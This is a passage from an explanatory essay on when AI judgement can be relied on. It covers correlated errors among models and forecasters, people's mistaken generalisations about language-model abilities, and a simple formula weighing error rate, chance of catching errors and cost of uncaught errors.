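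Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose three people each err 10 per cent of the time, but in 4 cases out of 100 they are all wrong together, perhaps because they read the same newspaper. Their majority then errs 5.1 per cent of the time, which makes the single model slightly better than the group. The case for using a group, whether of people or machines, therefore depends on how much its members' errors overlap.

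Different AI systems seem to have a lot in common. In the study by Strimling and colleagues, models from different companies made correlated errors about social norms. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the ten best-placed bot makers who answered a survey had all used recent versions of GPT-5. Adding more bots did not help in the summer tournament, where a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the Pros, far below the −0.26 of the best ten. Weak bots explain at least part of that gap, but combining so many forecasts should have cancelled out much of the error if the bots' mistakes had been independent and unbiased.

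People and machines can also make the same mistakes. Astral Codex Ten reports that both the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have underestimated AI progress every year. Earlier in 2026, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which may work badly in a field that changes so fast. Some experts think instead that these underestimates amount to one large error, because different AI abilities tend to advance together.

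Market prices might stop correcting such mistakes. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, predicts that AI systems will soon dominate prediction markets. If those systems also started from the market price, each one's forecast would depend partly on the others' forecasts. If they all made the same error, their agreement could then look like independent confirmation.

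### What people expect a machine to get right

A more accurate machine can still make its users worse off if they rely on it for the wrong things. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people decide where to rely on one. They showed participants whether a respondent had answered one question correctly, then asked whether the same respondent would answer another correctly. They collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks, from mathematics to moral reasoning.

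People generalised in consistent ways, which the researchers could predict with language-processing software. For example, someone who sees a correct answer to a physics problem might expect whoever gave it to be able to do simple arithmetic. That is a safe guess about a person, but a language model may solve the physics problem and fail at the arithmetic. The researchers found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

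Switching to a model that is better at every task can make a person less accurate overall if she starts relying on it for a task she does better herself. Suppose an old model plans routes correctly 80 per cent of the time but correctly predicts which friends will turn up only 20 per cent of the time. Its owner notices, so she uses it only for routes and predicts who will turn up herself, with 85 per cent accuracy. If she faces both tasks equally often, she is right 82.5 per cent of the time. A new model scores 90 per cent on routes and 60 per cent on friends. Because its routes are so good, she lets it predict who will turn up as well, and her overall accuracy falls to 75 per cent. It would have risen to 87.5 per cent if she had kept making those predictions herself.

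High stakes may not protect against this, even though they make people use a machine only where they feel sure of it. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the machine is worth using only where it is right more than 90 per cent of the time. But if a few impressive answers have made its owner certain about the wrong tasks, she will use it on those, and the mistakes will do a lot of harm. Models newer than GPT-4 may have more even abilities, but they also give people more impressive answers to generalise from.

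### Where a different understanding is enough

These cases suggest comparing a machine with a person on a particular job by the average harm their errors cause. That harm is roughly *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L*, where *e* is how often the decision-maker errs, *c* is the chance that someone catches the error in time, and *L* is the average loss from an uncaught error. Benchmarks usually measure *e* but not *c* or *L*.

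The other two terms can reverse the ranking. Suppose a machine errs 5 per cent of the time and a person 10 per cent, and an uncaught error does the same harm in either case. Colleagues catch 70 per cent of the person's errors because they know the mistakes people tend to make, but only 20 per cent of the machine's, which look unfamiliar. Errors then go uncaught in 4 per cent of the machine's decisions and 3 per cent of the person's. If the colleagues could check the machine's outputs directly and catch 80 per cent of its errors, only 1 per cent of its decisions would contain an uncaught error. One phone call can confirm that the café is open, however the machine came to suggest it. It is much harder to check whether a proposed compromise is the fairest one available.

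When conditions are familiar, *e* stays close to its value in the tests. The forecasting results are therefore good evidence about questions that resemble those in the tournaments and resolve within months, but poor evidence about a crisis unlike any in the record. Someone can also make conditions unfamiliar on purpose, as happened in Go. There is little risk of this for a system that arranges lunches among friends, but more for one that divides money between rivals.

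Fast feedback keeps *L* small. If two friends miss each other at the café, they lose half an hour, and the system that sent them there can learn from the mistake before the following week. Feedback helps less if the system cannot change, or if an error goes unnoticed until it causes a disaster.

A meeting can also fail because of what the partner expects, even if the machine makes no mistake about the town. When the students shared out the discs on a board, a fixed rule about distance achieved a better joint result than a language model did. Such a rule is also easy to explain to a partner, who can then predict what it will do in a new position. The partner's expectations matter fully in a matching game, but not for a forecaster whose clients only read a number.

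The conditions can partly replace each other. A machine can work safely in unfamiliar situations if people can check each output. It can also work safely when nobody can check its outputs, if errors do little harm and soon become obvious. But neither safeguard helps two people who are already on their way to different places and cannot contact each other.

Setting the monthly catch for the lake meets almost none of these conditions. A limit even slightly too high ruins the fishery within months, and the early signs are easy to miss. A warm summer could change how fast the fish breed, and any captain who expects to leave soon has a reason to mislead the system about her catch. If a machine has a better average record than the fisheries officials, they could still use its estimate as one of several independent estimates to compare before they set the limit.
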